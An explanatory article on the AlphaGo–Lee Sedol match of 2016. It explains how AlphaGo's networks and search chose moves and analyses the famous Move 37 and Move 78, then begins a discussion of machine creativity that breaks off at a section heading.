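# AlphaGo's Move 37 and Lee Sedol's Move 78

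## The match in Seoul and how AlphaGo chose its moves

In March 2016, in Seoul, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo. Two moves from the match became famous. AlphaGo played move 37, a shoulder hit, in game two, and Lee played move 78, a wedge, in game four, the only game AlphaGo lost. After the match, Google put the chance of each move being played at 1 in 10,000. That number came from AlphaGo's calculations, so its meaning depends on how the program chose its moves.

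### The game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture and remove an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by filling every empty point next to it. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent. The match used Chinese rules, under which each side counts its own stones plus the points it surrounds, and White gets 7.5 extra points because Black goes first. The half point prevents a draw.

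Players count lines inward from the nearest edge, which is the first line. Most opening moves go on the third or fourth line. The edge already closes off one side, so a player needs fewer stones to enclose territory there than in the centre. Stones on the first two lines enclose too little to be worth the move, while stones far from the edge leave room for the opponent to play between them and the edge. The third line is safer for territory, and the fourth gives up some of that safety for influence over the centre.

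A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. It presses the opponent towards the edge but usually lets them take solid territory there. A wedge is a stone placed between two of the opponent's stones to split them. It often fails because it has opposing stones on two sides from the start.

Professional ranks run from 1 dan to 9 dan, the highest. Amateurs and online servers use their own dan scales, so an online 9 dan is not the same as a professional 9 dan.

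### The match

Lee, a 33-year-old 9 dan with 18 international titles, expected to win easily. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* placed him among the top three players in the world, though Ke Jie of China led the ratings at the time. AlphaGo had played only one professional, Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan. In October 2015 it beat him 5–0 in formal games, but he won two of the five faster informal games they played that week.

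Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second countdown periods, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a running report by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2016). The winner would receive $1 million, and the players would complete all five games whatever the score. At the Four Seasons Hotel, Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, sat across from Lee, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board and relayed Lee's moves to the program.

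| Game | Date (2016) | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

Every game ended in a resignation. The rules called for a random draw of colours in game five, but Lee asked to play Black, and Hassabis agreed. Lee had just won with White, and he thought a win with Black would be worth more. Move numbers count both players' stones, so Black plays the odd moves and White the even ones. Move 37 was AlphaGo's nineteenth stone of game two.

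### Two networks and a search

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns. The number of possible games therefore has some 360 digits, far too many games for any computer to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduces the search with two neural networks. The policy network narrows it to a few plausible moves per turn. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program need not play every line out to the end. The paper covers the version that beat Fan Hui.

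DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human players. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for every legal move. It trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that people had played online on the KGS Go Server. At each position, training raised the probability of the move the human had chosen. On positions kept out of training, the most accurate network predicted the human move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. For the match, DeepMind used a smaller, faster network that predicted the human move 55.4 per cent of the time.

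The players in those games held KGS server ranks of 6 to 9 dan. Most players at these ranks are strong amateurs, although professionals play on the server too. Over a third of the games were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. For this network, a "human move" therefore means a move that a strong KGS player would make.

DeepMind then copied the network and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. A win counted +1, a loss −1, and nothing else counted, so the program had no reason to prefer winning by thirty points to winning by half a point. Some press accounts wrongly describe the reward as territory. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games.

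DeepMind trained the value network last. It first used whole human games, but the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. To fix this, DeepMind generated over 30 million new games and took a single position from each. In each game, the imitation network played the opening moves, the computer made one legal move at random, and the self-play network finished the game. The value network learned to predict the winner from the position just after the random move. This probably helped it judge positions that people seldom reach, though Silver and colleagues gave only variety in the data as the reason.

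Monte Carlo tree search joins the two networks. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position by running a great many simulations, each of which goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the simulation follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches the edge of the tree built so far.
2. The program evaluates the position there in two ways and averages them. One is the value network's estimate. The other is a rollout, a quick playout to the end of the game by a much cruder move predictor.
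3. The result goes back up the path, updating the running average and the visit count of every move along it.
4. Once a move has collected enough visits (the threshold started at 40), the position after it joins the tree, and the policy network assigns a probability to each reply.

The score in step 1 is:

**Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)**

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a 50 per cent win rate) to +1 (a certain win). P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before the search explored it. "Total visits" is the number of simulations that have chosen any move from this position, and "visits to this move" is the number that have chosen this one. The constant c sets the weight of the second term and was 5 in the match against Fan.

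The second term is a bonus for moves that look plausible but have had little attention. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the prior guides the search early on and the results guide it later. If every move in a position had the same Q, the rule would distribute visits roughly in proportion to the priors, and a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would get its first visit after about 10,000 simulations. That would not take long for the position on the board. Hassabis put AlphaGo's speed at 10,000 positions a second, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). If the first few visits go well, Q rises and the move gets more visits, whatever its prior. Several moves deeper in the tree, a position may receive only a few hundred visits in all, so a reply with the same tiny prior will most likely get none.

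When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest Q, because a high average can come from a few lucky simulations, while a move gets thousands of visits only if it keeps doing well. If the two criteria select different moves, the program searches longer.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

By the end of training, DeepMind had two policy networks, one that imitated people and a stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues tried both for the priors and found that AlphaGo played better with the weaker imitation network. They presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. A search needs candidates to compare, and a network that puts nearly all its probability on one move supplies few. The self-play network was still the better basis for the value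 network, which AlphaGo used to help evaluate the positions it searched.

The 1 in 10,000 is a figure of the first kind. After game two, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, checked the program's calculations for Move 37 and found that number as the probability of a human playing there. "That's how it guides the moves it considers," he said in *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). The number is an estimate of how often people would choose the move, not of how good the move is. In the formula, a low prior counts against a move, and Q has to make up the difference.

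The same article takes the number to mean that no professional would make the move. The training data can't support that claim, given whose games they were. The network also estimated the figure by generalising from similar positions rather than by counting past games, since a position 36 moves into a game has almost certainly never occurred before. An estimate this small for a single position is almost impossible to check, but it is still low. With around 300 legal moves available, a network that had learned nothing would give each of them about 1 in 300, so 1 in 10,000 means the network had learned to expect people not to play there.

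Before the search used the network's probabilities, AlphaGo rescaled them with a setting called the softmax temperature, which was 0.67 in the match against Fan. By the usual convention, a value below 1 raises the probabilities of likely moves and lowers those of unlikely ones. Neither Google nor Silver specified whether the published figure comes from before or after this rescaling, which adds a little to the uncertainty about what it means.

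### The version that played Lee

All of this describes the program as it was in October 2015, five months before the Seoul match. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives the main account of what changed, and describes the Seoul version as similar to its predecessor in most regards. DeepMind now trained the value network on fast games that the full AlphaGo program, including its search, had played against itself, and repeated that cycle several times. It also made both networks larger and trained them for longer. The program ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own machine-learning chips, instead of 176 graphics processors.

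The passage doesn't mention any change in where the priors came from. Given that and Silver's remark after game two, it is fairly safe to assume that the imitation network, or a larger one of the same kind, still supplied them in Seoul.

The changes added up to a great deal of strength. In DeepMind's tests the new version won more than half its games against the old one even after giving it a head start of three or four stones. The 2017 paper rated four versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

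| Version | Known for | Human games in training | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating Fan Hui, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Winning 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning from self-play alone, 2017 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

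After three days of training, an early version of AlphaGo Zero played the program that had beaten Lee, under the time limits used in Seoul, and won all 100 games. The AlphaGo of March 2016 was stronger than Lee over five games but still far from the best possible play, so either of the famous moves could have been a mistake. To check, players have since reviewed the games with KataGo, a later and much stronger open-source program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing itself.

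## Move 37: the shoulder hit in game two

AlphaGo had won the first game and was playing Black when game two began on 10 March 2016. Its move 37, played on the right side of the board during the opening, was so unexpected that the English-language commentator thought someone had relayed it wrongly.

### The position

Go players name each point by a letter for its column, counted from the left, and a number for its row, counted from the bottom. They skip the letter I, so column P is the fifth from the right edge. (A reader who counts the I will look one column too far to the right.) *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between games two and three, gives the points that matter here:

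| Point | Line, from the right edge | Its part in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Q11 | Fourth | Lee's stone, move 36 |
| P10 | Fifth | AlphaGo's shoulder hit, move 37 |
| P11 | Fifth | Lee's reply |
| Q10 | Fourth | The reply that seemed to secure the right side for White |
| P7 | Fifth | The move a commentator expected from Black |
| S7 to S10 | Second | Where White's border ended up late in the game |

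Lee had played Q11 to claim the right side. AlphaGo placed its stone at P10, one point diagonally below Q11 and toward the centre.

Players normally use a shoulder hit against a stone on the third line, where it gives away less territory. A third-line stone has two points between it and the edge, and a fourth-line stone has three, so pressing down on a fourth-line stone offers the opponent 50% more territory for every stone in the row. Just over half the points on the board lie on the first three lines, so this looks like a bad trade. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says P10 looked at first like a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole side with Q10.

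The stone's height was only part of the problem, because P7, the more normal move, is also on the fifth line. P7 would have supported Black's stones in the lower right and prepared a slide into White's area at R8, without pushing White's stone at Q11 into making solid territory.

Lee played P11 instead of Q10 because he felt he had to defend the centre and the upper part of the board, which P10 also affected. That left the area below Q11 open, and late in the game AlphaGo forced White's border back to the second line, two lines closer to the edge than Q10 would have put it.

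*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) connects the shoulder hit with two earlier moves that had looked premature, moves 15 and 29. Move 15 was a peep, a stone that threatens to cut through a gap between enemy stones. Professionals usually save this peep for much later, and never play it before extending their own position along the bottom. AlphaGo had played elsewhere at move 13 instead of extending. In Kierulf's account, move 29 and then the shoulder hit made the plan work, and Black even ended up with 10 points of territory on the right side, which the shoulder hit had seemed to give to White.

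### The reactions

Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan, was commentating on DeepMind's English broadcast with Chris Garlock of the American Go E-Journal. Redmond suspected a transmission error and suggested P7, a reasonable suspicion because Aja Huang was placing AlphaGo's stones by hand. Garlock also thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, was in Seoul for the match. He found the move odd at first, then told Cade Metz of WIRED that he had never seen a human play such a move and called it beautiful.

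The evidence that Chinese professionals laughed at the move is much weaker. It is a second-hand account in emeraldemon's *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a discussion of the game on the Go forum Life in 19x19. One user had seen comments about a move that made Gu Li, a Chinese 9 dan, and other professionals laugh and rate it as the play of a 4 or 5 dan professional. The user asked whether this was the shoulder hit. Another user assumed it was and replied that Gu might have to reconsider. Even if the story is true, the professionals still rated the move above the level of most Go players.

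*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes answering Move 37, while other accounts say about 12. He was away from his chair for part of that time, with his clock running.

Opinion changed within hours. SHINE, a Shanghai news site, reported that commentators first thought some of AlphaGo's moves might be mistakes or algorithm errors, then decided they must have been deliberate. According to the British Go Association, Redmond told reporters after the game that AlphaGo had played "innovative and dangerous looking moves" and made them work. The opening especially impressed him. He said in Hassabis's running report that he had already thought AlphaGo strong in the middle game and endgame, and that it was now strong in the opening too.

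In September 2016 DeepMind published detailed commentaries on all five games, which Fan Hui had prepared with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, both Chinese 9 dans. In them Fan praised AlphaGo as "unconstrained by human biases", as Garlock (2016) reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*. Fan had been working closely with DeepMind by then, so he was not a detached judge.

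### How a 1-in-10,000 move gets played

David Silver gave Metz the 1-in-10,000 figure the morning after the game. It is the move's prior, an estimate of how likely a human would be to play the move, not of how good the move is. When Silver and colleagues illustrated how AlphaGo chose a move against Fan Hui, they printed only network probabilities above 0.1 per cent, ten times the figure for Move 37.

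A small example shows how the search can still reach such a move. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from the game. They use the selection rule from the previous section, with the constant c at 5, and compare a rare move with the policy network's favourite:

| | Favourite | Rare move |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (P) | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Average result (Q) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Visits so far | Half of the total | None |
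| Score after 10,000 visits in total | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Score after 90,000 visits in total | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0 + 0.15 = 0.15 |

The starting Q of 0 for the rare move is an assumption. In the 2016 paper, a new move starts with no visits and no accumulated results, so its average result is undefined. Zero is the natural choice because it represents an even game.

After 10,000 visits the rare move's score is still well below the favourite's, so the search doesn't try it. But the rare move's bonus grows with the square root of the total visits, while the favourite's bonus shrinks as it is visited more. The two scores cross at about 58,000 visits. Hassabis quoted a speed of 10,000 positions a second. If each visit counts as one position, AlphaGo would reach that total in around six seconds of the two hours it had for the game.

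The result of the first visit determines how soon the search returns to the rare move. If the visit raises the move's Q to 0.20, a win rate of 60 per cent, the search returns to it immediately. The move's bonus halves, because the formula divides by one plus the number of visits, but its score is now about 0.26 against the favourite's 0.12. If Q instead falls to −0.10, a win rate of 45 per cent, the score drops to about −0.04, and the search doesn't return until the total reaches roughly 680,000 visits. A low prior therefore delays a move's first trial and, if that trial goes badly, the second as well.

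Real first visits are noisier than this, because half of each result comes from a single rollout, which can only end in a win or a loss. The other half is the value network's estimate, which stays the same for about the first 40 visits because the search keeps evaluating the position right after the move. The early results for a move like P10 therefore depend heavily on whether the value network can judge a position that human players hardly ever produce.

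AlphaGo predicted that a human would be unlikely to play P10, but chose it because the search results were better than those for the alternatives. The British Go Association's match report describes Move 37 as one that AlphaGo rated as good but a human would never play. The claim about humans is too strong for a 1-in-10,000 chance, as is a statement on Google Arts & Culture that "no experienced human player would ever have played it".

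### Had anyone played like this before?

In emeraldemon's thread, Robert Jasiek pointed out that Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese 9 dan famous for building territory in the centre, was known for similar moves. According to Jasiek, Takemiya would play as high as the sixth line to reduce an opponent's area, even though this let the opponent take territory on the fourth line. He also played the 5-5 point (fifth line from both edges) against an enemy stone on the 4-4 point. Jasiek thought Takemiya would have approved of AlphaGo's move.

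The second example closely resembles Move 37. A stone at 5-5 is diagonally next to a stone at 4-4, on the side facing the centre, so it is a fifth-line shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone. This is the same shape as P10 against Q11, but in a corner. Jasiek named no particular games, and he said Takemiya played this way when he was building a huge centre. His examples are still enough to reject the strong version of the legend, that AlphaGo invented a kind of move humans had never considered.

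They don't contradict the 1-in-10,000 figure, which applies to one point in one position. A player can know the shape and still not think of using it on the right side at move 37, with P7 available. Google described AlphaGo's unusual moves as ones that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". The first half fits Move 37 better, because strong players knew what a high shoulder hit was and had been trained to think it gave away too much.

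### Was it a good move?

The best independent evidence comes from KataGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo and found that it would have made one other exchange (a move and its reply) first, then played the same shoulder hit that had baffled the commentators.

This is one review with one version of KataGo, which uses the same general method as AlphaGo, and strong programs can share blind spots. But if P10 had been a lucky blunder, a much stronger player would probably have avoided it, so it's fairly safe to call the move good, though it was perhaps played one exchange too early.

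### Did it win the game?

Most of what people said at the time suggests that Move 37 was not the turning point, although the British Go Association's report says it "apparently" was. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* states flatly that the move did not win the game, and cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. On the day, the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was leading.

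AlphaGo's own estimates don't single out Move 37 either, at least as Hassabis described them. According to the American Go E-Journal, he told reporters that the program had been confident of winning from the midway point and that its confidence kept rising in the second half. The game lasted 211 moves, so the midway point was around move 105, nearly 70 moves after the shoulder hit. AlphaGo may well have begun the game slightly pessimistic, since the commentaries DeepMind published in September noted that AlphaGo's data favored White.

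Right after game two, Lee said he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played a near-perfect game. But two days later, after losing game three, he said he had missed chances in game two. These statements can both be true, since a player may not notice the chances he missed until he reviews the game.

Even the final margin is uncertain. The British Go Association's match report puts Lee more than 10 points behind when he resigned, while its news item from the day, *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), puts AlphaGo only a few points ahead. Nobody counts the score after a resignation, so both figures are estimates. If the smaller estimate is right, the game was close enough for a few late errors to decide it.

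Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9 dan, blamed such errors. He thought Lee played safe, reached the endgame and then lost through mistakes in overtime. By the end Lee was in his last 60-second period, while AlphaGo was in its first. Move 37 could also have mattered by using up Lee's time, since he spent about a sixth of what remained on his reply. But he used up his main time in games three and four as well, without a Move 37, so the lost time was probably a minor factor. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes the move as a psychological blow too, and compares it with Garry Kasparov's match against the chess computer Deep Blue, in which it estimates that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual level.

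Some of the other candidates for the decisive moment were on the opposite side of the board. Redmond reviewed the game in a May 2020 video, *AlphaGo to Zero*, and viewers added their recollections in the comments. One recalled that Lee's first regret in the post-game analysis was cutting at E5, in the lower left, instead of playing F4. This viewer remembered that Takao Shinji, a Japanese professional, had thought White came out of that fight clearly better. The viewer was most convinced, however, by Redmond's explanation that the fight favoured Black because Black could squeeze White from the centre. Two viewers remembered that Myungwan Kim, the 9 dan who commentated for the American Go Association, was most impressed by a different AlphaGo move, at D14 on the left side. One of them recalled Kim saying that if AlphaGo knew D14 worked, Lee had no chance. These comments were written four years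 after the game, so they can't settle which move mattered most, but they do suggest that more than one AlphaGo move puzzled strong players following the game.

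## Move 78: the wedge in game four

Lee had already lost the match when game four began on 13 March 2016, and he was playing to avoid a 5–0 defeat. He had White and was behind again when he played move 78, a wedge in the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and resigned about a hundred moves later.

### The position

The first 11 moves repeated those of game two, according to the British Go Association. Lee then took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, which he planned to break into later. Go players call this strategy *amashi*. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports Redmond's view that Lee had been trying it since game two and that it had finally worked. The strategy makes the whole game depend on one late invasion, and Lee would have lost if AlphaGo's centre had become solid territory.

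apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, posted the position on the forum Life in 19x19 the same day. This is the part of the board that matters, with AlphaGo's black stones as X and Lee's white stones as O:

```
      H  J  K  L  M  N
13    .  .  O  .  .  X
12    .  .  .  .  X  X
11    .  .  X  W  X  O
10    X  .  a  b  .  O
 9    .  O  .  X  .  O
```

W is the wedge at L11, between Black's stones at K11 and M11. AlphaGo replied at *a* (K10), the exact centre of the board. Most professionals who studied the position closely came to prefer *b* (L10). A stone there would have left the wedge with only one empty point next to it, L12, so Black would have been threatening to capture it. K10 made no such threat, and White's stones in the centre eventually broke out.

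The move left Lee short of time. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* says he had used up much of his clock and had to scramble through the moves that followed. He ran out of main time, used up two overtime periods and then played on his last one for nearly two hours, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). AlphaGo took about a minute to answer the wedge, which was normal for it.

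### "Divine move"

Shenzao (2016), in *A Divine move in recent times?*, traced the most famous compliment for move 78 to Gu Li, who called it a divine move, or "God's move", during the game. A questioner quoted him at the press conference afterwards. English-language accounts turned this into "God's Touch" or "Hand of God".

Redmond told the same press conference that the move was brilliant and had surprised him (Lee and Park, 2017, *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*). He expected it to surprise most players. Song Taegon, a 9 dan who commentated in Korean, said Lee Sedol now seemed to read AlphaGo better, and he expected a much closer fifth game.

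### Does the wedge work?

Myungwan Kim had doubts about the wedge during his live commentary for the American Go Association, where he looked at L10 and found no answer for White. Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5 dan, searched for one after the game and didn't find it either. Cho Hyeyeon, a Korean 9 dan, wrote that the wedge didn't work. By the next day Redmond had changed his mind, and Garlock found him convinced that the "brilliant" move had not worked.

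An Younggil, an 8 dan who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, posted what he thought was Black's strongest line:

1. Black L10, White J11
2. Black J10, White G11
3. Black F10, White K12
4. Black G10, which protects against a cut at H14

White still has moves in the centre after this, but An and Kim both judged the result not good enough. The last move is easy to miss. One amateur in apetresc's thread worked out several ways for White to escape after L10, then realized he had overlooked G10. According to another forum member, An said he hadn't seen L10 while watching the game.

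Gu Li and Ke Jie were rumoured to have found lines that favoured Lee. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same thread, checked recordings of both players' commentaries and found that they discussed the wedge but not L10. Gu calling the wedge a "divine move" is therefore weak evidence that it works against the best reply.

KataGo's analysis supports the sceptics. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo, playing Black after the wedge, would keep a comfortable lead. The note is two sentences long and gives no figures, but KataGo's strength gives its evaluation considerable weight. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human player, played a current version with a two-stone head start. *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (Jeong [정], 2026) treats his win in the second game, after more than a month of preparation, as a notable achievement. The 2020 version was weaker than the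 one Shin played, but still far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016.

Lee might still have had a difficult but playable game after L10. In one analysis that a forum member passed on, White responds by reducing Black's area at the top by about 10 points and gaining about 15 on the right.

Black probably stays ahead after the wedge with correct play. But if Black really was ahead, no White move could have won against perfect replies, and the best Lee could do was set a problem that his opponent was likely to get wrong. Solomon first called the move "the strongest bluff", then decided that this was disrespectful. A player who sets a trap knows a better move exists, whereas the wedge was probably White's best move as well as the most complicated one. It was a very good practical choice, since both an 8 dan and AlphaGo missed the answer, but "divine" is too strong if it means that the move won by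 force.

### From move 79 to move 87

During the game, Hassabis posted that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 but realised it only around move 87. He then explained that "realisation" meant the output of the value network, which was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87", as NPR (2016) reported. AlphaGo therefore played K10 and at least its next three moves while it still estimated that it was well ahead.

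A 70 per cent win rate is a substantial lead by AlphaGo's standards. In game five its estimate passed 70 per cent by move 68, and it never lost control of the game. *Game 5*, Fan Hui's commentary on that game, describes how AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that let a group of its stones die, which looked like another collapse. Fan checked the data and found that the win rate had barely changed, so AlphaGo was not "confused the way it had been in game 4". In game four the sudden fall in the estimate showed that something had gone wrong, which a strange-looking move alone could not have shown.

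After move 87, AlphaGo's play became strange. The British Go Association describes moves that seemed designed to test Lee but only lost points, and apetresc thought AlphaGo threw away all the potential it had left in the position. AlphaGo played this way because its training counted only the result, not the margin. When it was behind, a crude threat could score better in the search than a sensible move that led to a narrow loss, because in some simulations the opponent failed to answer the threat.

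This is a reasonable gamble if the simulated opponent makes the same mistakes as the real one. AlphaGo's rollouts used a crude move predictor that could miss answers any professional would see at once. Lee answered accurately, even in overtime, and each failed threat left Black worse off. The threats may also have pushed the bad outcome deeper into the search tree, where the program was less likely to reach it.

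Another possible explanation was the opposite habit, playing safe when ahead. AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, so some of its moves in winning positions looked slack. IEEE Spectrum considered whether this had given Lee his chance, but members of the DeepMind team attributed it to surprise instead.

### Surprise or misjudgement?

David Silver said before game five that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 78, so it "had to start replanning at that point". IEEE Spectrum pointed out that a human with plenty of time would have studied such a strange move closely. But AlphaGo had what Silver called "a simple time-control strategy", which he thought DeepMind might improve.

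A low prior matters here because the search can reuse earlier work. The program has already examined many of the positions that follow an expected move, but after an unexpected one it starts almost from nothing. Suppose AlphaGo spent a minute on move 77 at 10,000 positions a second, and every simulation went through the move it eventually chose. If visits to White's replies followed the priors, the wedge would have received about 60 of the 600,000 visits, just past the threshold of 40 at which the search adds a position to its tree and begins to compare answers to it.

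But this can't be the whole explanation, because the wedge's prior no longer mattered once Lee had played it. Every simulation now started from a position that included the stone. AlphaGo had another minute, enough for roughly 600,000 more positions, and still chose K10. Its estimate then stayed high for several moves. Another forum member, yoyoma, argued in the same thread that a little more thinking time at move 79 would probably not have helped, because the problem was too deep in the search tree.

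The analysis of L10 supports the same conclusion. If Black stays ahead after L10, then AlphaGo was still ahead when Lee played the wedge, and it lost its lead by choosing the wrong reply rather than by failing to foresee the move.

Aja Huang discussed the mistake in a lecture on 29 June 2016, at a conference on computer games that Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) describes. wineandgolover, in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started a forum discussion of the talk, and yoyoma contributed notes from the video. Huang's slide offered two possible causes, each with a question mark:

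- **The horizon effect.** A program can't take account of a consequence that lies beyond the depth it searches. The refutation of K10 may have been too deep in the tree.
- **A weakness in the value network.** The training set may have contained too few similar positions for the network to judge this one correctly.

The two could easily have worked together. A search that stops early relies on the value network to judge the position where it stops, so an error there can hide a problem only a few moves further on. The low prior may also have contributed indirectly. DeepMind trained this value network on games AlphaGo had played against itself, with the policy network's priors guiding the search. If AlphaGo seldom played wedges like this one, its training games would have included few of the positions that follow.

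Huang said the latest version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly. Judging by yoyoma's notes, DeepMind seems mostly to have trained the program for longer rather than written a special rule for such positions. Someone in the audience asked Huang how many other such positions remained, which fixing this one did not show. Silver had already said after game four that it was "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur", according to beSUCCESS, a Korean technology site. Later superhuman Go programs, including KataGo, also had blind spots.

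### Two moves at 1 in 10,000

Google gave the same odds for Move 37 and Move 78, and WIRED presented the two moves as a machine and a human each finding a move the other side could not have expected. Both figures estimate how likely a human would be to play the move, but they may not be exactly equal. A forum member recalled Hassabis putting the probability of the wedge at less than 1 in 10,000, but Hassabis told BBC radio only that it was vanishingly small.

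The two moves had little else in common. Move 37 was one of AlphaGo's own options in the position on the board, so AlphaGo could use its whole search to test it. Move 78 was an opponent's reply, and while AlphaGo was choosing the moves that led up to it, the wedge lay several steps down the search tree, where a reply with such a low prior would probably get no visits. Even at move 77, when the wedge was one step away, it would have got very few visits unless the first results had looked good for White.

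The 1 in 10,000 figure also doesn't measure how likely Lee was to find the move, because the network had learned mainly from strong amateurs' online games, while Lee was a 9 dan who had thought hard about this particular position. Nor was the wedge an exotic shape. One forum member called it an ordinary type of tactical move that AlphaGo should have seen, though another replied that the surrounding stones made it unusual. Redmond's surprise suggests that it was still hard to predict.

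The two moves also differ in later analysis. KataGo would have played Move 37 after one extra exchange, but it would have kept its lead against Move 78.

### What Lee said about it

Lee was more modest about the move than most of his admirers. At the press conference, he said he had expected an easier way into the centre and feared another loss when it proved difficult. He said Move 78 was the only move he could find and that the praise bewildered him. His account fits the view that the wedge was the best try in a bad position. Janjevic (2016) reported in *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* that Lee thought the program had more trouble playing Black and handled unexpected moves badly.

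Lee gave himself less credit for the win as time went on. When he retired in November 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated", as *Former Go champion beaten by DeepMind retires after declaring AI invincible* (2019) reported. In the same interview, he attributed his win to a bug in AlphaGo's response to a tricky move. On a Korean television show in 2020, he said he had won because luck was on his side, according to Kim Seul-gi in *Lee Sedol*.

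In an August 2026 interview with Yeon (연, 2026), *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, Lee said he would certainly accept the challenge again and considered it an honour to have been the first to face AlphaGo in such a match. He regretted knowing too little about AI and not preparing enough. With better preparation, he thought, the match might have gone very differently.

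## Whether Move 37 was creative, and what the two moves came to stand for

Lee Sedol said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw Move 37. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) quotes his remark in the documentary film *AlphaGo* (2017) that moves humans may have thought creative "were actually conventional".

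David Silver also called Move 37 "an example of something being creative" in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). The article's subtitle credits him with the phrase "the essence of creativity", but he qualified it with "almost" and was describing AlphaZero, a later program that learned without any human games.

### New, surprising and valuable

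Discussions of whether Move 37 was creative usually start with the definition by Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, that an idea or artefact is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. Halina applies this definition to AlphaGo and thinks the program meets it.

Move 37 was surprising, but surprise alone is little evidence of creativity, since even a random move can surprise people. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) recounts that in 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue surprised Garry Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating.

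Whether Move 37 was new depends on the standard. Boden distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. AlphaGo wasn't copying a known answer, but Takemiya Masaki had reportedly played the same shape in corners, so the move used an existing shape in a new way.

Value is easier to judge in Go than in most creative work, because somebody wins and stronger programs can re-examine each move. KataGo's analysis supports Move 37, though less strongly than the move's reputation suggests. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, wrote in an online discussion that modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes over Move 37 and the next few moves. Both players also had other options that were about as good. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still calls the move decisive, which is hard to reconcile with Wu's account. Move 37 passes Boden's test as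 one of several good moves.

Because a game of Go has a clear result, DeepMind could also score millions of practice games automatically, which made AlphaGo's training possible. Move 37 is therefore decent evidence that a program can be inventive where such a score exists, but much weaker evidence about art or other fields where people disagree about what success is.

### Exploring or transforming

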